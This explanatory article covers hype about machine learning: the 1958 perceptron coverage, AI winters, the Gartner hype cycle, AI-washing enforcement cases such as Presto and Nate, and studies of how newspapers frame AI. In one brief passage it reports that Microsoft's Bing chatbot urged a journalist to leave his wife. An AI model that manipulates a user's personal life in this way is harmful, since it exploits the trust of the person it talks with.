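# Overhype in public discussion of machine learning: how news coverage and online communities shape expectations of AI

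## What hype, expectations and adoption mean

Overhype in public discussion of machine learning is the spread of expectations about the technology that do not come true. The claims usually start with the companies and researchers who build the systems. Journalists report them, and people on online technology forums repeat and dispute them. Managers and members of the public form beliefs from these claims, and some respond, for example by buying a product or worrying about a job. Sociologists and communication scholars study how such expectations form, while economists and statistical offices count how many firms use the technology. Comparing the two kinds of work requires careful definitions, because "hype", "AI" and "adoption" each have several ordinary meanings, and the same forecast can be inflated under one meaning and timid under another.

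### Machine learning and AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the older and wider term, and covers any attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Machine learning is one approach to AI, in which engineers give a program examples and a procedure for adjusting itself until its answers fit them, instead of writing out the rules for a task. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how this works for neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's chatbots. A network consists of many simple connected units. Its builders collect a representative sample of inputs paired with the right outputs, and whenever the network gets one wrong, an algorithm changes the strengths of the connections. The rival tradition, symbolic AI, relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols and dominated the field for decades.

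Newspapers often write "AI" where an engineer would write "machine learning", because machine learning has drawn so much of the money and interest since about 2012. The public used the term "AI" loosely long before that. At a 1984 panel of AI researchers, the science journalist Mitch Waldrop remarked that people made "essentially no distinction" between AI and computers in general. The blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) reprinted his comment because it still seemed to fit. Anyone who asks the public what it expects of "AI" is therefore asking about something rather vague.

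### Hype and overhype

In everyday speech, hype means exaggeration. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of AI coverage in three American newspapers, uses a stricter definition that requires both hype rhetoric and rising attention to the technology. Hype rhetoric is talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, with plenty of superlatives. Under this definition, neither exaggerated claims that draw no extra attention nor a surge of sober reporting counts as hype.

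Attention is judged against earlier levels, so fifty articles a year can count as hype if there were far fewer before. Fifty articles will hardly influence a whole public, though, and Vicsek and colleagues add the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the total volume is also large. The result also depends on the starting point. In the three newspapers they studied, AI coverage grew from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023 after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. The year from mid-2021 to mid-2022 therefore looks like a time of hype compared with 2012, when attention was much lower, but not compared with 2019, when it was higher.

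Scholars disagree about whether "hype" includes fears. Vicsek and colleagues, like most sociologists of technology, use the word only for enthusiastic projections, while others include visions of catastrophe. The wider use has some merit when the fear rests on a high estimate of what the machines can do. The idea that AI will take everyone's job, for example, raises expectations of the technology just as a sales pitch does. The investigative journalist Marché Arends lists it among the stories that reporters pass on without questioning, in a discussion that Hendrix (2026) published as *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*.

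The two-part definition of hype does not require the claims to be false. Overhype is the narrower term for hype whose expectations turn out higher than what happened by the date given. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Because the claim came with a date, it could be checked, and by 1978 it had failed. Olazaran records that Minsky denied having said it, so readers may have taken from the magazine an expectation that Minsky never held.

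### What expectations do

The sociology of expectations is a branch of research based on the observation that a promise can have effects long before anyone knows whether it is true. Its standard definition of expectations, from Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), is "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The innovation scholar Harro van Lente and two co-authors similarly describe hype as "collectively pursued explorations of the future that affect activities in the present", a phrase that Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) use in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*.

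Investors put money into a field because they expect it to pay, and researchers choose problems that attract funding. A shared picture of the future also lets firms, officials and scientists who have never met work towards the same thing. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody can yet show that it is useful. Expectations have similar effects on a smaller scale inside organisations. According to research summarised by Lewis and colleagues, people at the Associated Press found it easier to justify their work and move resources towards it when they presented it as an "AI project".

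Money for one promising field often comes from another. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that total funding very seldom grew, and that each exciting new field pushed something else aside a little. This is one reason overhype matters even when the hyped technology works. The effect of forecasts on funding also makes overhype harder to judge, because a bold forecast may come true partly through the investment it attracted, and a gloomy one may cut funding to a field that would have succeeded.

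### The perceptron and the AI winters

The expectations reported in the press for one early machine-learning project went far beyond what reporters had been shown. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron, a learning machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to the press in Washington. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that the device was only one difficult step away from instant speech translation. The reporters had seen a simulation on an IBM computer, which learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran points out that this program could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size, because it compared images by how much they overlapped, not by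 their shape.

Rosenblatt contributed to the hype himself. In the summer of 1958, he announced in his laboratory's magazine a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). Later in the article, he conceded that the basic version, left to itself, ended up giving the same answer for every input. He later complained that the popular press had covered the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster.

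Olazaran disputes the usual account, in which the boasting provoked a backlash and funding went elsewhere after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what perceptrons could not do. Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to win large grants well before the book appeared, at a time when the funders of American science wanted quicker practical returns, and neural-network researchers had been open about the limits of their systems. Interest revived in the late 1980s. Software now recognises faces and translates speech with much larger networks, so a good part of the 1958 forecast came true, but about half a century after it was presented as one step away.

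Researchers call the slumps that follow disappointment AI winters. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Some people expected the second. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the record of a 1984 panel, describes a "deep unease" among experienced researchers, during a commercial boom, that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. Three years after the panel, the market for LISP machines, computers built specially for AI programs, collapsed. Such forecasts can also be wrong. Vicsek and colleagues note that in the early 2020s a few commentators thought AI had lost momentum and might be entering another winter. ChatGPT then arrived in late 2022.

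### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known picture of this rise and fall is the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time in five stages. An "innovation trigger" draws attention to early demonstrations. Some first successes then raise hopes to a "peak of inflated expectations", and failed projects lower them into a "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", persistent users slowly learn what the technology is good for. At the "plateau of productivity", expectations roughly match performance and use becomes widespread. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement and much debate. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) offered the charts to businesses as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and an aid in deciding when to adopt a technology.

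The hype cycle curve makes sense as a warning to buyers, but it has done poorly as a description of how technologies develop. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) followed internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that their patterns varied a lot. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and reported inconsistencies. An analysis of every Gartner chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. Its explanation is that people remember the technologies that were overhyped and later succeeded, and forget the rest.

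Other researchers have found several peaks where the model has one, small bursts of hype or disappointment within a longer trend, and optimistic and pessimistic stories circulating at the same time. Vicsek and colleagues also note that hype rhetoric and media attention may not rise and fall together. For AI, this means that neither a coming crash can be inferred from a peak in enthusiasm, nor a later plateau of steady use from a fall.

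*The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, an essay about corporate computing departments, makes a simpler comparison between attention and use. It draws one curve for how useful a technology is to these departments and another for its publicity, which can be gauged from trade articles, conferences and vendors' advertisements. According to the essay, many technologies get the most discussion before these departments put them to real use. Testing whether machine learning fits that pattern requires data and clear definitions of what the data measure.

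### Adoption, need and the expectation gap

An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who use AI, under a stated definition and over a stated period. Changing the group, the definition or the period can change the rate. A survey will produce a higher rate if it counts every firm that has ever tried a chatbot than if it counts only firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks.

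The unit of counting matters just as much. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, nine employ 10 people each and the tenth employs 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 200 of its staff work with it. The firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm once, is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers, is 91%. The share of workers who use AI themselves is 20%. All three figures are correct, and a headline could use any of them.

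The expectation gap puts a number on how wrong a forecast was:

expectation gap = expected share − observed share at the same date

A positive gap means that people expected too much, and a negative one that they expected too little. Suppose someone had forecast 50% adoption for the ten imaginary firms. The gap is +40 percentage points against the firm-weighted rate but −41 points against the employment-weighted rate, so the same forecast is too high by one measure and too low by the other. The expected and observed values must therefore be for the same quantity, group and date. Many of the most striking claims about AI can't be tested this way because they lack a date or a measurable quantity.

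An organisation needs AI if AI would do one of its tasks at a worthwhile cost, whether or not it has bought any. A shop that calculates sales tax from a fixed table is better served by an ordinary program than a trained one, because the rules can be written down. An insurer with a million handwritten forms to sort has a pattern-recognition problem for which rules are hard to write. Yet the shop may have an AI subscription because its competitors do, while the insurer may have none. Adoption rates are therefore weak evidence of whether organisations need AI.

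### From claim to belief

After the first claim and before anyone counts users, other people pass the expectation on, and any of them may amplify it by giving it more reach or force than it had at its source. *The New York Times* gave claims about the perceptron more reach, and the Frankenstein headline gave them more force. In the discussion that Hendrix published, the political scientist Jascha Bareis adds that critics can amplify a claim, since attacking a sensational prediction also puts it before an audience.

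Online communities are suspected of being echo chambers, groups whose members mostly hear people who agree with them, so that shared views go unchallenged and may harden. Researchers can use records of who reads and answers whom to check whether members meet disagreement, but they need to measure members' opinions repeatedly to find out whether those views harden. Even then, members who are enthusiastic about AI may have been enthusiastic before they joined.

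An expectation about AI usually begins with a claim by a company or laboratory. A newsroom decides whether to report it and whom else to quote. Readers take the story to an online community, where others repeat, mock or correct it. Some of them come away believing, for example, that most firms in their trade will be using AI within two years. After two years, a survey of those firms can measure the difference between expected and actual adoption.

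## Where strong claims about AI come from

The companies that build or sell an AI product usually make the first claims about it. Strong claims are easy to make and can bring these companies customers, staff and investment. Outsiders find the claims hard to check because they cannot see the code, the data or the people who keep a system running. Researchers and famous technology figures also benefit from strong claims, more often through funding or attention.

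### Companies and their investors

Share prices are the clearest measure of the reward because they respond within days. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced, with little detail, that it would turn to AI and rename itself NewBird AI. Its share price rose 600%, according to Fortune (2026). A single jump could be a fluke, so economists compare many firms.

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what managers said about AI with the AI staff they employed at 721 listed American firms between 2016 and 2024. All the firms had mentioned AI on an earnings call, the quarterly conference call in which managers present results to investors. Li excluded the information and technology industries, in order to study firms that use AI in their business, not those that sell it. ChatGPT filtered the transcripts so that only passages about a firm's current, in-house AI work remained. Employees' résumés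 supplied the jobs. The two measures are:

AI talk = 100 × uses of AI terms (weighted by how closely each relates to AI) ÷ all words in the transcript

AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs ÷ all jobs with a description in the previous quarter

A hypothetical firm with 2,000 described jobs, 30 of them in AI, has an AI walk score of 1.5, the percentage of those jobs that are in AI. If its managers mention AI twice as often next quarter and the firm hires nobody, its talk score doubles and its walk score stays at 1.5.

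Li found that firms that talked more about AI had larger share-price gains around their earnings announcements, while firms with more AI staff did not. Over the following 180 trading days, only AI staffing was associated with better returns. Managers whose own wealth depended heavily on the share price were more likely to increase AI talk without adding AI staff. These correlations can't prove intent, but they fit Li's explanation that managers under pressure to raise the share price now will announce first and perhaps invest later.

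Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied Chinese listed companies between 2018 and 2025. They report that firms whose claims about AI most exceeded their investment in it beat the market for three to six months after a disclosure, then lagged it from six to twelve months after. The gap between claims and investment was wider at firms that had trouble raising money, which had more to gain from impressing investors.

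### Public figures and the launch of ChatGPT

Li's sample leaves out companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose claims reached far more people than any shoe company's. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how such companies, their leaders and the press together "hyped" ChatGPT "into being" between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis collected material from the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions, and picked 86 *New York Times* articles by hand from several hundred search results. The study also covers posts, blog entries and statements by 17 public figures, including OpenAI's head Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Bareis found these 17 people by tracing who referred to whom. Bareis then read all the material for metaphors, stories and cultural references, and grouped them into four themes.

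Bareis calls the earliest theme "strategic ignorance", meaning that companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. A language model writes by predicting the next fragment of text from patterns in its training text. ChatGPT could not look anything up at its launch, yet its opening page invited users to "Ask me anything!". Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released a few months earlier, also got facts wrong, and it flopped. Bareis puts much weight on the first impression that ChatGPT made but did not compare the quality of the two programs, so users may simply have liked ChatGPT better.

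"The weird and eerie", a mixture of awe and alarm, came next. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". In February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Stories like this made the chatbots seem powerful and drew more attention to them, though they were hardly advertisements.

In "the battle", *Times* reporters described the technology companies as rivals in an arms race. They used the language of war more than the executives did, though quoted company sources can push a news story towards the company's view. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race".

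Bareis's last theme, "crossing the line of the normal", covers visions of salvation and of catastrophe. Altman said that AI's benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". In March 2023 the signers of an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, but none of the companies did. In May a second group signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech that September, which gave it far more reach.

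The study is good evidence that these themes were circulating and that the same few people appeared repeatedly. It doesn't show how common each theme was, because Bareis worked alone, read one newspaper and did not count the themes. Bareis also acknowledges having no data on investment. A more serious problem is that Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible from the start, so the study can't show whether the claims were exaggerated.

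Bareis draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on "bullshit" to argue that the people who drive hype are indifferent to the truth rather than lying. That may describe the wording of a sales page, but a warning can be sincere even if it draws attention to a product. The argument is less convincing for Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed both of the 2023 documents and took the same worries to the US Senate.

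### Researchers

Academic researchers also have incentives to make strong claims. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that much AI hype begins in research, before reporters or marketing departments are involved. Thais defines hype as any claim about what a system can do that sound experiments or theory don't support, so even a dry sentence in a little-read technical paper can be hype.

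Thais describes a cycle of funding, representation and imagination. Private investors pay for much of AI research and expect quick returns. Thais cites an estimate of $93.5 billion in private investment for 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Researchers therefore gain by stressing how fast and how new their work is and saying less about its reliability. Thais, following an earlier scholar, calls this incentive the "novelty trap". Researchers also compete on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions used to rank systems. A researcher whose model does well on a multiple-choice benchmark may write that the model understands language.

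Journalists, who often lack the training to question strong claims about AI, pass them on to a public that already knows thinking machines from science fiction. Researchers grew up with the same fiction, and it influences what they try to build and how they describe it. Investors then fund whatever seems closest to the imagined machine. Thais's main example is the money that went into ever larger models, in the belief that size would lead to general intelligence.

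Thais's examples include the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to get better figures for its marketing. Another is the software firm Epic, which sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside auditors found that the tool missed most cases.

Thais collected no new data for this argument, and the cases prove only that overclaiming happens. They do not establish how many papers overclaim or whether funding is the cause. Comparing how researchers with and without company money describe similar results could test the effect of funding. Competition for funds does not always lead to boasting, as the openness of the neural-network researchers in Olazaran's history shows.

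### AI washing

AI washing means falsely claiming to use AI, or exaggerating how much one uses. The name comes from "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, lists several forms. A firm may relabel a rule-based program as "AI-powered", advertise a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work, or call a product "smart" or "intelligent" without giving any technical detail. Elsayed also includes ethics pledges with no policy behind them, but the narrower meaning used here excludes these because they are promises about conduct.

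The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what firms tell investors, has treated some AI washing as a breach of existing law. In March 2024 it announced its first cases, against two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia lacked the capabilities it claimed, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

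Presto Automation, which sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, is an example of how a firm can produce an impressive figure. It told investors that it was "eliminating human order taking" and reported that more than 95% of orders went through without "intervention". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a later version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

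Of 100 orders on the first version, 95 might therefore have been taken without restaurant staff, but all 100 still needed a human order taker. Presto's managers knew about the problem. In January 2023 one executive warned colleagues that the company was quoting its figures to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, since the software did recognise speech. Presto had also called the technology its own, although every unit in commercial use relied on another company's system until September 2022. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

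A larger case, over the shopping app Nate, was still undecided in mid-2026. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, while the government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero". Justice Department prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger told staff to keep the real automation rate secret. Saniger pleaded not guilty. Earlier cases against companies ended in settlements, so Quinn Emanuel expects this one, if it goes to trial, to be the first courtroom test of how far AI-washing liability extends.

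### How common AI washing is

Enforcement cases show that AI washing happens, but they are too few and too selective to establish how common it is. Studies of company language cover many more firms, but they measure the gap between what firms say about AI and what they invest in it, not the share of firms that mislead anyone.

Li found that how much firms talked about AI did not predict their AI hiring, even two years later. AI staffing did predict AI patents, so the hiring measure seems to reflect real AI work. But some honest firms would also talk more about AI without hiring for it. Managers may mention an existing AI team more often, and describe it accurately, because investors ask about it. A firm may also announce a project in good faith and later cancel it.

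Wen and Guo likewise found that AI rhetoric did not predict later investment in China. They measured rhetoric by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in financial reports by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave to investor slides. They measured investment from patents, AI assets on the books and the pay of technical staff. The closest figure to a rate of AI washing comes from another Chinese study they cite, in which about 30% of firms slanted their announcements to suit investors. Those announcements were about "digital transformation" in general, so the figure does not show how common AI washing is.

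A count of mentions is even less informative. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of American annual reports mentioning AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024, but some of those mentions are warnings about AI's risks rather than promotion. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* cautions that such documents record what a firm discloses, not whether it has adopted the technology.

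AI-related lawsuits by groups of investors have become more frequent. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counted 15 in those six months, compared with 16 in all of 2025. They made up 13% of the main group of filings but nearly three-quarters of the losses that investors alleged, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). However, lawsuits are only accusations, and the increase could reflect more false claims, more money at stake or more interest from lawyers.

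### Ambitious claims and inflated ones

Some strong claims by AI companies have held up. In 2017 researchers at the Google company DeepMind wrote that their Go program had reached "superhuman" strength "without human knowledge". By "without human knowledge" they meant that the program had learned without records of human games, and anyone could test "superhuman" by playing Go. The program beat an earlier version, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. Thais calls both phrases misleading because people designed the program, but the claim was true of Go and was inflated only if readers took it to be about intelligence in general.

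Dates matter as much as tests in judging claims about AI. Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was "almost" a solved problem, which gave no specific date. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now". Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so both were right that the technology could work, but Huang's "right now" was years too early.

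A forecast can include a date and a number and still be unsupported. The start-up GenesisAI, which ran an online marketplace for AI products, showed investors revenue forecasts as high as $250 million by 2024. The SEC alleged in *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) that the forecasts had no reasonable basis, because the marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. More than 4,000 people had invested a total of over $5.3 million. The company and its founder settled without admitting the allegations.

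The SEC objected to GenesisAI's lack of support for the forecast when the company made it, not simply to the forecast's failure. An honest company's well-supported forecast can still fail, which makes it overhype but not deceit. If a careless company makes a baseless forecast that happens to come true, the forecast is hype by Thais's definition but not overhype.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically splits a company's statements into single claims about AI and classifies whether the company's own images and videos support each one. The test set was built from 4,892 Chinese listed firms, and its labels were checked against the Chinese regulator's enforcement records. A customer could do much the same by hand. For example, anyone buying Presto's system could have asked who entered the orders, and the answer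 would have changed what the 95% figure meant.

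## How newsrooms choose and frame AI stories

News reports bring companies' claims about AI to people who would never read a press release or listen to an earnings call. An editor first decides what is worth a story, a reporter chooses whom to interview, and together they settle on an angle and a headline. Each decision can strengthen or weaken a claim. Researchers study these decisions mainly through content analysis, in which people or programs record the same features of each article in a large set, such as whom it quotes and whether it focuses on benefits or problems.

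### What sets off a story

In 2018 researchers at Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed how British news outlets covered AI. Nielsen, one of the researchers, later summarised the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. The team also thought the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve almost any problem.

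When an article starts from a company's announcement, the company has chosen the subject and the day, even if the reporter uses the launch to test the product rather than praise it. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, a professor of journalism at the University of North Carolina, said that newsrooms rarely go back to find out whether a product worked or whether anyone adopted it, because by then they have moved on to the next launch. If Porto is right, an inflated forecast gets a story when a company makes it and often none when it fails. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, said in the same article that the attention to big releases also leads reporters to underestimate the effects AI already has.

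Announcements are prominent outside the English-speaking world too. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, analyzed 3,560 articles centered on AI, drawn from 7,514 texts that mentioned it in 13 popular Brazilian outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. Software grouped the articles by shared words, and the researchers then read the ten most typical in each group. Uses of AI at work made up the largest group, with 1,089 articles (31%), followed by new products and how-to guides, with 632 (18%). Elections and regulation together got 290 articles, about twice as many as the sacking and return of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, over a few days in November 2023. The share of news mentioning AI also rose and fell almost in step with Google searches for it, with correlations above 0.9, so editors may be following their readers' curiosity as much as leading it.

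Some newsrooms hardly choose their AI stories, because they publish what news agencies and companies send them. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) analysed 724 online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023, with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline. South Africa and Nigeria produced nearly three-quarters of the articles initially found, so the study included only a random 100 from each. The news agency AFP supplied 15% of the final sample, and the technology site Research Snipers supplied 13%. Another 9% were press releases, written by the organisations they promoted.

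Nkoala and colleagues conclude that Western authors dominate the coverage, but their count is less clear-cut. African journalists and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, while Western news organisations and journalists together wrote 26%. Agency copy isn't always promotional. One AFP story in the sample reported critics' view that an open letter on AI backed by Elon Musk was a "hot mess" of hype.

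### Who gets quoted

In the British study, 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, a later analysis by Tech Policy Press, found that at least 60% of the people quoted or mentioned in *The New York Times*' AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American count includes people whom an article merely mentions. An article about a lawsuit against OpenAI that mentioned Altman would add him to the total even if its reporter had spoken only to the other side.

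Following one industry over a long period gives a better idea of what AI changes. Shorey and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automating Essential Work*, read 82 American articles about automation, robots and AI in recycling plants, published between March 2014 and February 2024. In the early years, reporters mostly quoted plant managers and local officials. The articles described machines that sped up the work but jammed on plastic bags, and people who had to clear the jams. After the first article about an AI robot working in a plant appeared in January 2017, reporters also began quoting technology companies.

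The claims changed along with the sources. Older machines were said to be faster and cheaper, while the AI robots were also said to be more accurate, at first than other machines and later than human sorters. In 2020 the founder of AMP Robotics, which makes the robots, said they were "more accurate at sorting waste than people are". Reporters wrote less about what might go wrong. None of the 82 articles quoted a recycling sorter, though sorters are well placed to know how often a robot picks up the wrong thing. The closest any article came to a worker's opinion was a start-up executive's remark that custodians were "fans" of its smart rubbish bin.

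AI was not the only cause of this change. In 2017 China, which had bought most of the world's discarded plastic, began to refuse badly sorted material, and in 2020 the pandemic made crowded sorting lines dangerous. Both events would have led reporters to look for technical remedies. At least one bold forecast was also largely right. In 2015 *The Atlantic* quoted the head of a waste-research foundation, who expected software like face recognition to help machines tell objects apart, and sorting robots now work in much that way. The hope that the robots would rescue the industry has held up less well, as articles from 2022 onwards reported that cities were suspending or limiting their recycling services.

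### Framing in three American newspapers

The most careful measurement of how sources relate to framing comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who studied the online editions of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. They searched a newspaper database for articles with AI as a main subject and kept the 208 that dealt with it in the title or first paragraph. The *Journal* had published 100 of these, the *Times* 60 and the *Post* 48.

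Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. They classified an article as benefit-framed if it gave more weight to what AI offers, and as cost-framed if it gave more weight to AI's difficulties, risks and failures. They counted benefits that the writer presented as certain or possible, but not those the writer called unlikely. They also noted hype rhetoric and disappointment rhetoric (statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations).

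To check that the coders understood the categories in the same way, Vicsek and colleagues had them code a subset of the articles and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If coders would disagree on 60% of articles when assigning codes at random, but actually disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. The values in the study were generally above 0.80, which Vicsek and colleagues describe as high reliability. Alpha measures only whether coders agree with one another, so it can be high even if they all consistently apply a poor category.

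Benefit framing dominated in 46% of the articles and cost framing in 37%. In the remaining 17%, neither dominated or neither was present. Only 18% of the articles mentioned benefits alone and 15% mentioned costs alone, so most were not one-sided.

The result varies considerably by newspaper. Benefit framing dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, 38% of the *Times*'s and 29% of the *Post*'s, while cost framing dominated in 27%, 43% and 50%. Because the *Journal* published nearly half the sample, it pulls the overall figure towards benefits. If each newspaper counted equally, the averages would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs, almost erasing the lead. The overall figure is better for describing what the three newsrooms published together, and the equally weighted one for describing a typical newspaper of the three.

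Vicsek and colleagues then checked whether each article quoted an invested source, meaning a person who develops or sells the AI product under discussion or hopes to attract funding for it. They used this category rather than a simple split between companies and universities because a professor who is building a system also has a stake in its success.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Benefit framing dominant | Cost framing dominant | Neither |
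|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| No invested sources | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% | 17.1% |
| All articles | 208 | 45.7% | 37.0% | 17.3% |

The overall benefit figure is the average of the three groups, weighted by their size:

(52 × 0.712 + 115 × 0.461 + 41 × 0.122) ÷ 208 = 95 ÷ 208 = 45.7%

The same sum gives a rough idea of how much the articles with only invested sources matter. If reporters had framed those 52 articles the way they framed the 115 with mixed sources, the total would have been:

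(52 × 0.461 + 115 × 0.461 + 41 × 0.122) ÷ 208 = 82 ÷ 208 = 39.4%

If the articles in these newspapers that quoted only the people behind a product had also quoted someone else, the share of articles with dominant benefit framing would fall by about six percentage points. The share with dominant cost framing would rise from 37% to about 40%, and benefit framing would no longer have a lead.

This is an association, so it doesn't show what would happen if editors insisted on a second source. The subject of an article influences its sources and its tone. A short piece on a new product will probably quote its maker and describe what the product does, while an investigation of a biased hiring program will quote the people it harmed. Reporters may also settle on an angle and then look for sources who fit it. The group without invested sources includes articles that quote nobody, and a columnist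 with a complaint about AI may not need to quote anyone. The newspaper also matters. Among articles with only invested sources, 38% in the *Times* still had dominant cost framing, against 7% in the *Journal*, because some *Times* journalists added criticisms of their own. A better test would randomly assign an independent source to half of a set of similar stories and compare the results.

### Hype and disappointment before ChatGPT

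Most of the 208 articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment could fill a whole article, including the headline. The *Times* looked back at IBM's Watson, which IBM had once promoted with grand visions, as "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". Even the *Journal*, the most favourable of the three, ran articles mainly about AI hype.

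Worries about the far future were rare. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and few raised the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The most common criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. The most common praise, in 57%, was that it did work well, and some articles contained both, about different products or tasks. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. In the 41% that compared the present with the future, most writers expected improvement. Articles with only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict improvement as articles with no invested sources.

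Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. Some of these articles described AI's progress as gradual and told readers to expect less. In late June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the *Journal* reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations". The *Times* was right that Watson had failed to live up to its publicity, but readers who concluded from such coverage that AI in general would change slowly expected too little.

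### Coverage since ChatGPT

Newspapers published far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, and researchers have reached different conclusions about the tone of the coverage. *Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen, compared *The New York Times* with *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. It found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also much tension and uncertainty. Journalists in all three countries compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and described governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it.

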